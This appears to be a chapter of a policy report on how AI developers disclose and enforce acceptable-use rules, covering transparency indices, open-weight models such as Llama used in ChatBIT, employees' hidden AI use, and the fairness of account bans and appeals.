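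No comparable figures exist for the rules on high-risk advice. Anthropic doesn't break down its ban figures by clause, so they don't show whether it has ever closed an account for skipping a review. Restricted uses are also much harder to police than most prohibited ones. If a clinic asks Claude for a new dose, Anthropic may see the request, but the doctor's review takes place at the clinic, and the disclosure to the patient might be a sentence in a letter that Anthropic never sees. The company could discover a breach through a complaint, an audit or a news report. An employer's own records are a more realistic check on a nurse or a recruiter than the developer's software.

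### How much developers disclose

Before 2024, outsiders knew very little about enforcement. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, all ten companies disclosed which uses they allowed and prohibited. But Klyman reports that only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

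Klyman's own study the next year found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of thirty developers. Anthropic's policies included 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and those of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi six. More developers explicitly banned misinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21), although all thirty banned illegal content in general. Klyman thought this showed that some developers cared more about their reputation than about harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that companies have less need to ban explicitly what is already a crime almost everywhere.

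A long list of restrictions is little evidence of enforcement, because a company can easily add a ban and never look for violations. Klyman suspected that some policies were mainly public relations. More encouragingly, the second index, in 2024, found that ten of fourteen developers disclosed some details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for enforcement actions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy on generative AI, though it may have closed accounts under its other terms.

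*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, came out in December 2025 and gave thirteen companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). These falls partly reflect a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine stayed the same.

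The new index has five questions about acceptable-use policies:

- Who may use the model?
- Which uses does the developer allow, restrict or prohibit?
- How does it enforce the policy?
- Does it publish statistics on enforcement?
- Do the rules differ between regions?

The question about statistics is an improvement, because a company can describe an impressive process that it hardly ever uses. But Wan and colleagues dropped the questions about reasons and appeals to make room for the new ones. The index therefore no longer tracks whether users learn why they lost an account, at a time when the number of Anthropic's bans has risen sharply.

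Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. The code may have led them to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

A 2026 report by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, looked at thirteen providers and reached a similar conclusion about harm. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) states that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. The Partnership on AI mentions one exception, child sexual abuse material, which providers do report. Without an estimate of the amount of misuse, nobody can tell whether 11.4 million bans are too many or too few.

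Developers could produce such an estimate without naming any users. They could have reviewers read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software did not flag, and publish the share that broke each rule. If reviewers found violations in 30 of 10,000 conversations and the software had flagged only 12 of those 30, it would be missing about 60 percent of violations. This would expose the private conversations of people nobody suspects to reviewers, so a developer should ask for volunteers or remove identifying details first.

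### Models that anyone can download

None of these methods works on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to copy. The developer can't see what people ask their copies or block the answers, and the old copies keep working even if it publishes a safer version.

Developers that release their main models this way still attach rules to them. They wrote twelve of the thirty policies in Klyman's study, and those policies listed slightly more prohibited uses on average than the others did. One reason may be that a developer gives up less by banning a use when it can't enforce the ban.

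Meta's policy for Llama 2 has a broad ban on uses that risk death or bodily harm, including the operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman points out that a robotics company could arguably breach this by using Llama to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Anthropic allows similar work if the machine has a supervisor and independent limits. Meta's clause might lead a careful robotics company to give up on Llama, but Meta would probably never find out if a careless company ignored it.

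The best-known breach came to light only because the people responsible wrote about it. In 2024, researchers linked to China's military described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had no account to close and no way to take the model back. A lawsuit would also have faced the doubts about copyright that Henderson and Lemley raised, and any judgment would have been difficult to enforce against the Chinese military.

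Some developers don't try to restrict use. Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, and xAI did the same with Grok-1. DeepSeek chose the equally permissive MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. By definition, open-source software can't restrict how people use it, so a company that wants to call its model open source has to give up its list of prohibited uses.

Rules for open models can still have some effect. Businesses usually want to avoid legal risk, so Klyman expects most of them to comply even if nobody monitors them. Developers may also pass their rules on through licences. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used the Llama 2 licence when Klyman wrote.

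Many companies also rent access to open models from a cloud provider instead of running the models themselves, and the provider can close an account. But it has to handle many different policies. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers in 2024, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 categories. Klyman found little evidence that providers had built the tools to enforce each policy separately. Providers could start by applying the few bans that nearly every developer shares, such as those on child sexual abuse material and fraud, to every model they host.

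To prevent the worst uses, such as building weapons, a developer has to act before it releases the model's weights. It can test whether the model gives dangerous help, remove some material from the training data, or decide not to release the model. A licence clause is a poor substitute, because people who want to build a weapon are unlikely to obey it.

### Employees who hide their use of AI

An employer can discipline its staff, but it may not know how they use AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and more than half said they had hidden their use of it. The true figures could be higher, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule. Many of the reported breaches could also be trivial, such as using an unapproved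 chatbot to shorten an email.

Hidden use leaves gaps in the records that a good policy depends on. If a hospital nurse types a patient's test results into a chatbot on his own phone, the hospital's logs won't include it. Harsher penalties might make the problem worse by giving him more reason to hide such use.

Staff will also find it hard to follow a ban if the tool saves them an hour a day and their employer offers no alternative. An approved chatbot with a contract that protects patients' data would remove much of the temptation. The rule should name the tools that staff may use. Klyman argues that most users aren't bad actors and may follow a clear policy even where enforcement has gaps. This is plausible, but it isn't based on measurement.

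A large employer could measure it fairly cheaply. For example, a hospital group might give half its wards an approved tool and a short training session, and the other half only the written policy. An anonymous survey after three months would show which group put less patient data into personal accounts. If the tool made a difference and the training didn't, the hospital group would know to spend its money on the tool.

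### Bans without due process

Developers write the rules, decide who broke them and impose the penalties. Klyman objects that nobody elected them to do this, and that individual users can't negotiate the terms. He expects AI companies to repeat the failures of social media platforms, which critics often accuse of enforcing their rules more strictly against minorities and dissidents. Monitoring users closely enough to catch violations also threatens their privacy. No AI Lockout more modestly demands that anyone who appeals should get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back".

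The usual reply is that a company, unlike a court, may refuse customers, and that a user who loses access to Claude can switch to ChatGPT or download an open model. Detailed reasons would also help fraudsters avoid detection, and no company could hold 11.4 million hearings, which would take 950,000 hours at five minutes each.

This reply justifies banning many accounts without a prior hearing, but not handling appeals poorly. Only 398,000 people appealed. Carefully reviewing every case for ten minutes would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 75 full-time staff working for six months. Anthropic can surely afford that, yet on its help page it warns of longer response times than usual.

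Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays can switch easily, but the software company with twelve hospitals may need months to test another model.

A developer could tell banned users which clause they broke and roughly when, but keep its detection methods secret. Fraudsters learn little from hearing which clause they broke. A reviewer who took no part in the ban should then decide any appeal by a fixed deadline. Developers should give business customers notice and a chance to fix the problem before cutting off their access, unless waiting would put someone in danger. If one nurse misused a software company's chatbot, the company could then block that nurse and keep the service running for everyone else.
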